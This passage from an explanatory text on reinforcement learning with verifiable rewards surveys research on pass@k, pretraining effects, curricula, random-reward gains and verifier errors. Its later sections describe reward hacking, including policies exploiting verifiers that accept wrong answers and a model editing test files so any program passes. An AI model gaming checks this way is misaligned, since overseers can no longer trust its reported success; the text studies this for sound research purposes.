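The second model scores better on KL divergence and on a single attempt, but the first is more likely to find the right path at least once in a group of eight attempts.

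In another experiment, the graphs had 8, 16 or 24 intermediate layers, and a small share were too hard for the model to learn. The final KL divergence grew in proportion to path length, while the final coverage profile stayed the same. Chen and colleagues designed both tasks to make the measures diverge, so the experiments show that cross-entropy can be misleading, but not how often it is. In similar work on ordinary language models, described in *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026), models that scored higher after fine-tuning on worked examples sometimes ended up weaker after identical reinforcement learning.

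### Formats, methods and habits

Coverage measures how probable good responses are but doesn't explain why. They are probable partly because a base model writes programs that parse and equations with matching brackets, and has seen standard methods such as factoring thousands of times.

To trace such behaviour to its source in the pretraining data, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, pretrained models from scratch on text mixtures they controlled. The mixtures combined general mathematical writing with sets of solved problems in recognisably different styles. TinyGSM has 12.3 million solutions written as short programs. OpenMathInstruct1 also uses code, but in another format, and OpenMathInstruct2 has 14 million solutions in ordinary language. The researchers then trained the models on grade-school word problems with the usual pass-or-fail reward.

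The models quickly settled on the style of one source. One model with 150 million parameters initially wrote 62% of its solutions in the OpenMathInstruct1 style and 28% in the TinyGSM style. Within one pass through the training problems, it was writing almost entirely in the TinyGSM style, which had been less common but usually gave small models their best accuracy.

Training didn't always converge on the most accurate style. When the researchers doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in pretraining, the starting proportions were similar and TinyGSM solutions were still more accurate, yet the model converged on OpenMathInstruct1 and ended up less accurate than the first model. A model with a billion parameters converged on ordinary language, although that was its rarest style at the start. Pretraining determined which styles were available, but neither their initial frequency nor their initial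 accuracy fully predicted which one the model would converge on.

Pretraining also affected how much reinforcement learning helped on harder problems. After reinforcement learning on the grade-school problems alone, the billion-parameter model whose pretraining included all three sets improved from 33.4% to 43.8% on MATH-500, a set of harder competition problems. A model whose pretraining included only TinyGSM improved from 4.8% to 9.6%, still far below the first model's starting score.

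Styles and methods don't fully explain why some models learn more than others. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, compared two base models of about the same size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as $(30 - 25 + 3) \times 4$. Both models began with similarly low scores. After 250 steps of identical reinforcement learning, Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama about 30%.

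The researchers looked for four habits in the models' solutions:

- verification, or checking an intermediate result
- backtracking, or abandoning an approach that isn't working
- subgoal setting, or breaking the problem into smaller steps
- backward chaining, or working back from the target

Qwen showed all four habits more often than Llama before any reinforcement learning. To test whether the habits caused the difference in how much the two models improved, Gandhi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on Countdown solutions that displayed them, written by a stronger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With reinforcement learning, Llama then improved about as much as Qwen.

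Two controls tested whether Llama had merely learned to write longer answers. The example solutions had no reasoning in one control and meaningless filler as long as the real reasoning in the other. Llama stayed at about 30% to 35% with both. Another set of examples showed the right habits but always reached a wrong answer, and it worked as well as the set with correct solutions. Llama evidently didn't need to see correct answers, though the wrong solutions still came from a stronger model and may have taught it something about searching well.

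The effect didn't depend on Countdown examples. Gandhi and colleagues selected web pages about mathematics that showed the habits, had another model rewrite them as questions with reasoning and answers, and continued pretraining Llama on 8.3 million tokens of the rewritten text. Llama again matched Qwen. It improved little when the same amount of text, rewritten in the same way, contained few of the habits. This is good evidence that the habits matter, but it comes from two small models and one puzzle whose answers are unusually easy to check.

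The habits probably help because they turn one rollout into several attempts. Suppose each idea for a puzzle has a 5% chance of working. A model that commits to its first idea passes 5% of the time. If it can recognise when an idea has failed and has room to try ten independent ideas, it passes about 40% of the time ($1 - 0.95^{10}$). Extra length without checking gives no such benefit, which is consistent with the filler text result.

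A model can have enough of all this before pretraining ends. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to checkpoints from partway through pretraining, and by Qu's account reasoning improved substantially even at fairly early ones. But a model that knows every component of a solution may still never produce a complete one, as Qu found with small models trained on combinations of simple operations. The prior also includes shortcuts that pass a check without solving the problem, and training can amplify those in the same way.

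### Learning from wins without a text prior

Game-playing programs seem to be a counterexample. AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing against itself, without human games to imitate, even though a game lasts hundreds of moves and the reward depends only on who wins. Its predecessor, AlphaGo, started from human games. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a text on reinforcement learning and games, AlphaGo took weeks or months to train, while AlphaGo Zero took days.

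Unlike mathematics, self-play gives the learner an opponent at its own level. AlphaGo Zero began by playing against an equally bad copy of itself, so it won about half of its games, the success rate at which a pass-or-fail reward is most informative. Self-play also tends to stay near that rate, because the opponent improves whenever the learner does. *Deep Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for High-Dimensional Problems, a Survey* (2020) credits this sequence of increasingly hard tasks with producing strong play in backgammon, chess, shogi and Go.

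A game-playing program also chooses only among legal moves, so it never has to discover the equivalent of grammar. A finished game of Go has a winner however poor the play was, whereas random text almost never contains a finished solution to a problem.

A well-matched opponent can be better practice than a stronger one. *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026) compared training opponents for a card game. A program trained against its current self scored 43.5% against a fixed strategy called Smart, while one trained against its own earlier versions scored 40.6%. The first program also did better than one trained only against Smart. The paper suggests that a single fixed opponent leads to a narrow range of situations, while an equal one keeps exposing the learner's remaining mistakes.

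In self-play, a program can cycle through strategies and forget how to beat its earlier versions. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a remedy that brings back old opponents. One variant weights each opponent by $x(1-x)$, where $x$ is the learner's chance of beating it. This weight is largest when $x$ is one half. It is also the variance of a pass-or-fail score, so Microsoft AI's rule of keeping only problems with middling pass rates applies much the same preference to mathematics.

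The games therefore show that a learner can manage without a text prior if something else supplies early successes. Mathematics has no opponent that starts out weak, and the difficulty of a competition problem doesn't adjust to the learner, so a developer without a pretrained model would need a series of easier problems leading up to it. In theory, *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* cites a proof that training in stages can need only polynomially many samples where direct training needs exponentially many. But the first stage would have to be a task that random tokens sometimes solve, and later stages would have to cover language and arithmetic before the first competition problem. Pretraining on human text lets RLVR skip most of these stages.

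## Whether training can reach problems the model never solved

Plain GRPO learns nothing from a problem when every rollout fails, so it isn't obvious how a model could learn to solve a problem it never solved before training. Some researchers think it can't, and that RLVR only raises the probability of solutions the base model already writes occasionally. The formula for the optimal policy under a KL penalty fits this view, since a response that starts with zero probability stays at zero.

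But all of a model's responses depend on the same weights, so training on one problem could make a correct solution to another problem a thousand times more likely. Only experiments can show how often that happens.

### Counting problems solved in k attempts

Most of the experiments use pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled attempts passes. Pass@1 is ordinary average accuracy, while pass@k for a large $k$ measures how many problems the model can solve at all within that budget. Researchers estimate it by drawing $n \ge k$ attempts at a problem, counting the $c$ that pass, and computing

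$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k},$$

the chance that a random selection of $k$ of the attempts includes a pass. A problem with 3 passes in 128 attempts has a pass@1 of 2.3% and a pass@64 of 88%.

Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@k at large k. Suppose a base model solves each of 100 problems 5% of the time, and training makes it solve 60 of them always and the other 40 never. Pass@1 rises from 5% to 60%, but pass@128 falls from 99.9% to 60%.

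Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in almost all their comparisons. They compared base models with RLVR-trained versions, mainly Qwen2.5 models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B, on six sets of mathematics problems from grade school to AIME level. Both versions got the same prompt, without worked examples. The trained models solved more problems at $k = 1$, but the base models caught up within tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 points higher than its trained version at $k = 128$. Programming problems and mathematics problems with pictures gave similar curves.

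Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves, with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems, and tested it on 821 others from the same collection.

| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, test problems | Pass@256, test problems |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
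| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

On the test problems, nearly all of the gain in pass@1 came in the first 150 steps, and most of the loss in pass@256 came afterwards. The loss isn't universal, though. Reinforce++, one of the six algorithms the researchers compared, ended about half a point above the base model at $k = 256$ on both sets of problems.

The trained models rarely solved anything that the base models had missed. On the 2024 AIME, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. On about fifty programming problems, another trained model solved 20, and its starting model had solved 19 of those.

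Reduced randomness explains part of the narrowing. When Yue and colleagues raised the sampling temperature of a trained model until its outputs were as varied as the base model's, the trained model improved slightly at large $k$ but still trailed the base model. A 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's solutions beat its base model at every $k$, so the size of the network isn't the limit. Orney, Hamid and colleagues (2026), in *Poly-EPO*, later saw the same crossing with the newer Qwen3-4B, whose base version overtook the GRPO-trained one from as few as 32 attempts.

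### How much a pass or a failure proves

From these results, Yue and colleagues conclude that the trained models' reasoning was already present in the base models. In a strict sense this is true of any solution, because a language model assigns every string of tokens a probability above zero. They concede that even uniformly random tokens would produce a correct solution after astronomically many attempts. It is more useful to ask whether a solution turns up within a practical number of attempts, and the answer depends on how many attempts are allowed.

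Failures are just as hard to interpret. A model that fails 256 times in a row may still have a success rate as high as 1.2% (the upper end of a 95% confidence range). At that rate, more than three quarters of groups of 128 rollouts would contain a success. Training can also find solutions that evaluation would miss, because the sampling settings differ. Yue and colleagues used a temperature of 1.0 in their training runs. In their evaluations, they used 0.6, which favours likely tokens, and excluded the least likely tokens.

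A model can also pass a problem by guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that picked one at random would solve about 64% of the problems within 1,024 attempts. To check for guessing, Yue and colleagues read the passing solutions to problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, the base model had at least one correctly reasoned solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On the 2024 AIME, after the researchers removed problems that the model could guess without reasoning, the base model had one for 5 of 6 problems and the trained model for 4 of 6. They left out one ambiguous case.

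Their standard for correct reasoning may have been lenient. One of the two AIME solutions they print as correct adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, then calculates 437 plus twice 234 as 805 instead of 905. The two errors cancel, so the final equation and the answer, 73, are right. The solution is more than a blind guess, but its working contains mistakes that a strict grader would mark down.

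Guessing is a less likely explanation for the programming results, because a wrong program seldom passes a whole set of tests by luck. These base models probably did solve more problems at large $k$ than their trained versions, but that doesn't show that RLVR can't add anything. Yue and colleagues' runs lasted at most 450 steps, compared with 10,400 for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. On MATH-500, the 7-billion-parameter base model already solved 96.2% of the problems within 256 attempts, which left almost no new problems for training to reach.

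### Compositions, curricula and early checkpoints

Experimenters who invent a task can control what the model has learned before reinforcement learning starts. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this with artificial string transformations in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*. Their models first learned individual functions like $f$ and $g$, without seeing one applied to the output of another. Reinforcement learning then taught them to compute $f(g(x))$, and according to Qu, the ability to combine functions carried over to new settings.

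A model can learn two skills without learning to combine them. In *OMEGA* (2025), models trained on pairs of mathematical skills often scored above 69% on each skill alone, yet almost always failed when a problem needed both. No training problem required both skills at once, so the models got no reward for combining them. On problems that needed a new kind of strategy, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) also reports that practice on separate skills may not be enough for combined tasks, although practice on combined tasks improves the separate skills.

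*Select and Improve* (2026) is harder to reconcile with Yuan and colleagues, because its models did practise on combined tasks. Each task was a chain of three to five problems in finite-field arithmetic, with each result feeding into the next problem. Reinforcement learning greatly improved models that had seen chains of two problems during earlier fine-tuning, but it did not improve models that had seen none, even though they could solve the individual problems.

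In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) targeted ordinary mathematics problems that the model failed. They sampled 256 attempts per problem and picked about 20 problems near the limit of what the model could do, half just within it and half just beyond. A teacher model wrote solutions, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on them. They then ran GRPO on a set of problems that included hard ones but also enough that the model could sometimes solve. They did this for three rounds, measuring the limit again before each new round.

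Across five models, curriculum training raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points over the base models, whereas plain RLVR lowered it by 0.5. The base models left 538 test problems unsolved after 256 attempts, and the curriculum-trained models solved 226 of them. The curriculum-trained models left 350 problems unsolved in total, so they must have failed on 38 that the base models had solved.

These gains show that training that includes reinforcement learning can reach new problems, but we can't credit the outcome reward alone because the training also used a teacher's solutions. The base scores are also oddly low. Cai and colleagues measured a pass@1 of 17.7% for Qwen2.5-7B on MATH-500, about half of the 34.5% that Yue and colleagues found. An 8-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had already trained to reason scored only 15.2%. Something other than mathematical ability, perhaps a length limit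 or the answer format, may have lowered these scores. If so, a model that only learned to cope with it would also seem to reach new problems.

Plain RLVR caused a small average loss, but its effect varied widely between models. It raised the pass@256 of Qwen3-8B on the 2025 AIME from 12.2% to 36.7% and lowered that of a Llama model on MATH-500 from 73.6% to 55.4%. Any general claim that RLVR widens or narrows what a model can solve has to account for both results.

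*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* adds evidence from early in pretraining. The researchers pretrained a one-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens and applied GRPO to intermediate checkpoints. At the 4-billion-token checkpoint, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 on GSM8K from about 2% to about 18%, and pass@32 also rose substantially. When they first fine-tuned a checkpoint on worked solutions, reinforcement learning still raised pass@1 but lowered pass@32. They conclude that the fine-tuning causes this narrowing.

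That can't be the whole explanation, since Yue and colleagues' mathematics models also went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning and narrowed anyway. An immature model may have more to gain. The tests in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* also stop at 32 attempts, while some of the crossings Yue and colleagues saw appeared only after hundreds. The early results were fragile too. Training from some checkpoints between 4 and 10 billion tokens failed under some random seeds, and the headline figures cover only the runs that worked.

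Direct reinforcement learning was less effective on the harder MATH problems until the researchers added 10 billion tokens of text rich in mathematics and reasoning to pretraining. A model four times as large scored higher before and after reinforcement learning, but its gain was no larger.

### Knowing the parts without combining them

Qu argues that these studies disagree because their models started from different places. Two measurements describe the starting place. One is how often the model produces a complete correct solution within a feasible number of attempts. The other is how reliably it performs each step of a solution when someone supplies the intermediate result and names the next operation. Together they distinguish three regimes:

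- In the amplification regime, the model knows the steps and sometimes produces complete solutions. Reinforcement learning makes those solutions more frequent, so pass@1 rises much more than pass@k for large $k$.
- In the composition-limited regime, the model knows the steps but hardly ever puts them together. Reinforcement learning can teach something new here if a complete solution turns up at all.
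- In the acquisition-limited regime, the model lacks some of the steps, and it probably needs other training first.

Qu tested this with two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds three to the first digit, dropping any carry. Applying F and then G to 52718 gives 27185 and then 57185. Each problem required two to four operations, including both F and G. The reward was sparse but not outcome-only, because the verifier also checked every intermediate string, which rules out lucky guesses.

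Qu fine-tuned versions of three small models on different mixtures of examples, then trained each version with the same 150 GRPO updates. The table shows the results for Qwen3-1.7B on 150 new problems.

| Examples seen before reinforcement learning | Pass@1 before | Pass@1 after | Pass@64 before | Pass@64 after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| F only | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| F, and 300 compositions | 0.003 | 0.172 | 0.033 | 0.376 |
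| F and G separately | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| F and G, and 100 compositions | 0.064 | 0.452 | 0.180 | 0.482 |
| F and G, and 300 compositions | 0.751 | 0.988 | 0.893 | 1.000 |

The version that had learned F and G separately performed each perfectly but never combined them successfully, and reinforcement learning did not improve it. With 100 examples of compositions, its pass@1 reached 0.064, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 0.452. Pass@64 also rose, from 0.180 to 0.482, so training did more than raise the success rate on problems the model could already solve. With 300 examples, the model already did well before reinforcement learning, and most of the remaining improvement was in pass@1, as in the amplification regime.

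Gemma-3-1B seems to break the rule if one looks only at its test scores. After learning F and G separately, it also failed all 150 test problems in 64 attempts each, yet reinforcement learning raised its pass@1 to 0.476, as if RLVR had created the ability from nothing. But Qu found in the training logs that before reinforcement learning the model had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts. Those successes, possibly as few as six in 128,000 attempts, were evidently enough for reinforcement learning to work. If the model could solve the same share of the test problems, there would still have been about a 64% chance of it solving none of the 150.

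This could explain why Yuan and colleagues and *Select and Improve* got opposite results. Both trained models on compositions of skills that the models already had, but the models may have had rare successes in one experiment and none in the other. Nobody has checked whether this happened. Yue and colleagues' models fit the amplification regime because they could already solve most of the benchmark problems at large $k$.

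This account depends mostly on the measure of complete solutions. Models that had seen F and 300 compositions scored almost nothing when asked to perform G alone, yet they used G correctly in some complete solutions and then improved under reinforcement learning. They had a skill that the isolated test didn't detect. Qu acknowledges that the experiments don't show that measuring the separate steps improves prediction. The experiments also involve only small models and an artificial task whose solution steps are known in advance.

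The most capable systems have solved problems that no human had solved. In October 2026 an AI system from OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that the logic problem 3-SAT needs exponential time. Lance Fortnow discusses the machine-checked proof in "The Exponential Time Refutation" (October 2026). Anthropic posted its own refutation in "A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT" (October 2026), and an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm with no human input. No training text contained that solution, so AI systems can find solutions that people haven't written down. The result doesn't show how much outcome rewards contributed, because such a system also depends on pretraining, other kinds of training and how much computation it spends on the problem. A base model might have found the same algorithm given enough attempts, but measuring its pass@k on a problem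 this hard would take too much computation.

### When every rollout fails

If a model fails every attempt at a problem, its developer can sometimes wait for it to improve on other problems, as Microsoft AI does with its pass-rate filter. A larger training run has a better chance of finding a rare first success. Clay and colleagues gave several models a sparse reward for producing a film quotation. A model that produced it 3.5% of the time before training did so 99.9% of the time afterward, one that started at 0.5% reached only 10%, and one that started at 0.3% barely changed. A model that never produced the quotation in 10,000 samples before training still never produced it afterward.

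Training on easier problems first does not change the sparse reward. The model first earns reward on problems it can solve, and the developer hopes that what it learns carries over to harder ones. *Select and Improve* supports this for chains of problems, since a model that had seen two-part chains could go on to learn longer ones. The method needs a series of problems with no large gap in difficulty, which someone has to write or find.

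Demonstrations also leave the reward unchanged, but they show the model how to solve a problem. Cai and colleagues put them in the fine-tuning data, and Shi and colleagues' hint, which gives the model the correct answer, is a weaker form of the same help. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (Agashe, Srinivasa and colleagues, 2026) puts demonstrations in the prompt. At the start of training, half of the prompts began with two solved examples, and this share fell steadily to zero by the end. On a task of sorting words alphabetically, Qwen2.5-3B reached 75.7%, against 53.3% with ordinary GRPO. Most gains on the other puzzles were smaller, and with a different training algorithm the examples lowered performance on two of five tasks.

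The largest relative gain came in Q, a database programming language that is rare in pretraining text. The model solved 5.0% of the problems with GRPO alone and 26.3% with GRPO and demonstrations. Both runs also gave partial credit, such as 0.4 for a program that passed two of its five tests, and a bonus of 2 for passing all five. This is a shaped reward, even though it depends only on the finished program. With this reward but no demonstrations, 89.1% of the model's programs were valid Q and its programs passed 27.3% of the tests on average, but few of them passed every test.

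Partial credit gives failed attempts different rewards, so the model can still learn from a group with no passes. Clay and colleagues' AIME experiment showed that this can work very well with carefully chosen milestones, but it did not work for another copy of the model that the researchers had trained to avoid the correct solution. Under the shaped reward, that copy earned enough partial credit to raise its average reward to about 0.6, but it never reached the right answer.

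One compromise is to reward progress only where the sparse reward gives no signal. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of errors in verifiers, describes a method that consults a process reward model only when every rollout in a group has failed. This avoided the reward hacking that appeared when the same kind of model supplied the whole reward. Such a scheme brings back a shaped reward and the need to judge unfinished work, but it limits the damage a bad judge can do.

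Orney and colleagues reward variety instead of progress. Their method scores small sets of attempts by multiplying the share that pass by the share of distinct strategies, as judged by another language model. A set of four attempts with two passes and three strategies scores $0.5 \times 0.75 = 0.375$. A failed attempt can therefore earn credit for an unusual strategy if another attempt in the set passes. The method improved pass@k on unseen mathematics problems by up to 20% where GRPO had narrowed it. It doesn't help when every attempt in a group fails, because every set then scores zero. Adding a variety bonus to each attempt's reward would give even that group a signal, but when they tried this, the base model still overtook the trained one from about 32 attempts.

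### Gains from random rewards

All of this depends on the assumption that higher test scores mean the reward has taught the model something. In 2025, Rulin Shao and colleagues cast doubt on that assumption by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards. Gupta and Joshi report that its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models trained the same way improved little or got worse, and most of the Qwen gains disappeared on the 2025 AIME.

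A random reward favours no response over any other, so its updates should cancel out on average. Shao and colleagues traced the gains to clipping in the training objective, which usually applies to each token separately. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a token with a probability of 90% can rise to 100% without reaching the upper limit, but the objective stops rewarding further decreases once its probability falls to 72%. A token at 10% has limits at 8% and 12%. Random updates therefore tend to make common choices more common. On this explanation, Qwen2.5-Math improves because one of its common choices is to reason by writing code, which happens to work well for it.

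*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) offers the simpler explanation that the test problems were in the pretraining data. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On newly generated arithmetic problems, which could not have been in any model's training data, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) builds on this explanation and hypothesizes that training on uninformative rewards switches the model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers.

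Other researchers attribute the gains to the strength of the model. Gupta and Joshi report that these researchers consider the bias from clipping too small to teach anything and also found gains in models outside the Qwen family. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) treats clipping under random rewards mainly as a change in how varied the model's outputs are. The paper's training problems do not appear among the sources listed for Qwen2.5-Math, which partly answers the charge of contamination, but the model may still have seen the test problems.

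*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) suggests that memorised training problems do not explain every such gain. It trained a version of OLMo-2 with random rewards on prompts that had random tokens in place of the problem, so there was no training problem whose answer the model could have recalled. When the prompt kept its instruction to solve a mathematics problem, show the reasoning and put the answer on a final line, accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. The result was very different when the prompt contained only random tokens. The model may have learned to respond more consistently in a style it already had.

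Random rewards can also do harm. Clay and colleagues found that random rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B when all the prompts were mathematics problems, but had little or no benefit when the prompts were general conversations. With 100 mathematics prompts, random rewards lowered an OLMo 3 model's accuracy on GSM8K from 86% to about 32%. Clay and colleagues explain the difference by saying that random rewards reinforce whatever a model already tends to do, which helps if that is usually right. This explanation fits Qwen better than OLMo 3, whose accuracy fell even though it started at 86%.

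This unresolved dispute affects how to read the other experiments in this section. Yue and colleagues used Qwen2.5 models, MATH-500 and the 2024 AIME. If a base model has seen the answers to a benchmark, some of its successes at large $k$ may be recall, and gains after training are suspect for the same reason. In Shao and colleagues' experiment, correct rewards produced a gain only 7.7 points larger than random rewards did. Gupta and Joshi recommend that researchers include a run with random rewards, test more than one family of models, and use problems published after the model's training data ends. Of the 46 studies in their survey that trained a model, 44 used Qwen.

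## The difference between the goal and the test for it

A random reward carries no information about success, whereas a verifier's mark is supposed to carry nothing else. Many researchers have gone further and argued that a policy can't game such a reward. The argument has three premises:

1. The designer can state exactly what counts as success.
2. A program decides whether an attempt has succeeded.
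3. The reward pays for nothing else, so a policy that earns more reward must succeed more often.

Gupta and Joshi find this assumption in several influential works. DeepSeek chose rule-based rewards partly because they resist hacking, and the paper on PRIME, a training method, calls exact matching against a reference answer unhackable. In a review, Srivastava and Aggarwal argue that RLVR effectively eliminates reward hacking because a policy can't trick a compiler or a proof checker. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) calls program verifiers an "unusually honest source of reward", but its reward also includes an integrity audit that takes precedence over the verifier.

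### What a program can decide

All three premises hold in Go. Winning means having the higher score under the rules, so a program that applies the rules correctly will always identify the winner.

In mathematics and programming, the goal is separate from the program that checks it. A program can check exactly whether the final answer is 117, but a designer who wants sound reasoning wants more than that, and nobody has defined sound reasoning precisely enough for a program to check it in ordinary prose. Formal proofs come closest to allowing such a check, because a proof checker like Lean examines every step. But as Gupta and Joshi point out, Lean certifies only that the proof establishes the formal statement, which may not express the problem its author had in mind.

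Even when a designer can state the goal exactly, a program often can't decide whether an attempt meets it. Computer scientists have proved that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it meets its specification. A test suite checks only a sample of the possible inputs, so passing it doesn't prove that a program is correct. A function that takes two 32-bit integers has $2^{64}$ possible inputs, or about 18 billion billion. MBPP, a set of basic Python problems, gives each problem three tests.

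Answer checkers approximate the goal, which is a correct answer. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) gives the example of a model that answers $\frac{1}{e^2} - \frac{1}{6}$ when the answer key has $\frac{6 - e^2}{6e^2}$. The two are equal, but a checker that compares text would mark the answer wrong.

### Accepted errors and rejected correct answers

The intended reward $r^*$ is the reward the designer would give if they could judge every response perfectly. The emitted reward $\tilde r$ is the reward the verifier assigns. The two can differ in two ways.

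| | Verifier passes the response | Verifier fails the response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Correct response** | No error | Rejected correct answer |
| **Wrong response** | Accepted error | No error |

Each kind of error has a rate:

$$\rho^+ = P(\tilde r = 1 \mid r^* = 0), \qquad \rho^- = P(\tilde r = 0 \mid r^* = 1).$$

$\rho^+$ is the share of wrong responses that pass, which can differ greatly from the share of passing responses that are wrong. Suppose $\rho^+ = 0.1$ and $\rho^- = 0.2$, and the model solves a problem 10% of the time. Out of 1,000 responses, 100 are correct and 80 of those pass, while 900 are wrong and 90 of those pass. More than half of the rewarded responses are wrong, although the verifier marks 89% of all responses correctly.

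The third premise, that more reward means more success, fails when the verifier accepts wrong responses. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) study a verifier that accepts every correct response and some wrong ones. The average reward is the probability of a correct response plus the probability of an accepted error. If a policy's correct responses fall from 30% to 25% while its accepted errors rise from 5% to 40%, its average reward rises from 0.35 to 0.65 even though it has become worse at the task.

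Skalse and colleagues (2022), whose definition Moya and colleagues adopt, call a proxy reward hackable if one policy can have a higher expected proxy reward than another but a lower expected true reward. If any policy is allowed, a verifier is hackable if it accepts even one wrong answer. A policy that always writes that answer gets a reward of 1 and is never right, while a policy that solves the problem half the time and otherwise writes answers the verifier rejects averages 0.5.

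One rejected correct answer is also enough to make a verifier hackable, because a policy that always gives that answer is always right but earns no reward. Almost every real verifier is therefore hackable by this definition. The definition requires only that the verifier rank some pair of policies in the wrong order, so a verifier can be hackable even if training never moves from the better policy to the worse one.

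If a verifier sometimes rejects correct answers but never accepts wrong ones, a policy that always earns the reward must always be right. But if the verifier accepts some wrong answers, a policy can earn the full reward without solving anything.

### Where the errors come from

Gupta and Joshi identify four points at which errors enter training. The AIME problem whose answer is 117 can illustrate most of them.

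- **The reference answer.** If the author of the key counted (0, 0) twice, the key says 118. The verifier then fails every 117 and passes every 118, so one mistake produces both kinds of error.
- **Answer extraction.** A model that writes 117 outside the required box may get nothing, because the verifier doesn't find the answer.
- **The check itself.** A comparison can be too strict or too loose, and a test suite can leave out the inputs on which a program fails.
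- **Access to the grader.** If a model's code can edit the test files, it can make any program pass.

Errors of the first three kinds exist before training starts, but a policy with access to the grader can create new ones. Whether the errors are mostly false rejections or false acceptances depends largely on what the verifier checks. In the studies that Gupta and Joshi surveyed, answer-matching programs erred mostly by rejecting correct answers, while test suites erred mostly by accepting wrong programs.

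### Flawed reasoning and narrow programs

Whether a verifier is wrong to pass a solution can depend on what the designer meant to reward. One of the AIME solutions that Yue and colleagues printed as correct contains two arithmetic mistakes that cancel out. Passing it is right if the designer meant to reward a correct final answer, but an error if the designer meant to reward valid reasoning. A verifier's error rate is therefore undefined until someone has decided what the verifier is supposed to measure.

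The choice of test greatly affects how good a model looks. *Milestones over Outcome* (2026) tested models on geometry problems with checkable intermediate results. A 7-billion-parameter model trained only on final answers got 79.1% of the intermediate results right, but scored just 5.9% and 7.4% on two measures of whether the whole chain was valid. Some of that drop is expected, since a model with a 79.1% chance of getting each of ten independent results right would get all ten right only about 10% of the time. Rewarding the intermediate results raised the two scores to 15.2% and 17.4%.

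Final-answer rewards don't necessarily make reasoning worse. Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, report that RLVR often produces larger gains on measures that require both a correct answer and a valid chain of reasoning than on measures of the answer alone. They also warn that the written chain may not reflect the computation that produced the answer. A designer therefore can't fully verify the model's internal reasoning by reading the steps.

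Programs raise a similar problem. Suppose a function must say whether a year is a leap year, and its tests are 2000, 2023 and 2024. A program that checks only whether the year is divisible by four passes all three tests but is wrong about 1900. A program that returns "yes" for 2000 and 2024 and "no" for everything else also passes, but it is wrong about every other leap year. If the function has to work for every year, the verifier accepts two incorrect programs and gives them the same reward as a correct one. If the function only has to handle years from 1901 to 2099, the divisible-by-four program is correct.

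### How much of the signal survives

The effect of these errors on training depends on whether they are random or systematic. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) calls errors random if their probability depends only on whether the response is correct. The probability of a systematic error also depends on the problem or on other features of the response, as when a checker rejects every answer written in a particular format.

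Random errors have a simple average effect. A correct response passes with probability $1 - \rho^-$ and a wrong one with probability $\rho^+$, so

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r \mid r^*] = \rho^+ + J\,r^*, \qquad J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-.$$

GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, which removes the constant $\rho^+$ and leaves the intended signal multiplied by $J$. If a correct response passes 80% of the time and a wrong one passes 10% of the time, $J = 0.8 - 0.1 = 0.7$. Statisticians call $J$ Youden's index. The index is 1 for a perfect verifier, 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to correctness, and negative for one that passes wrong responses more often than correct ones.

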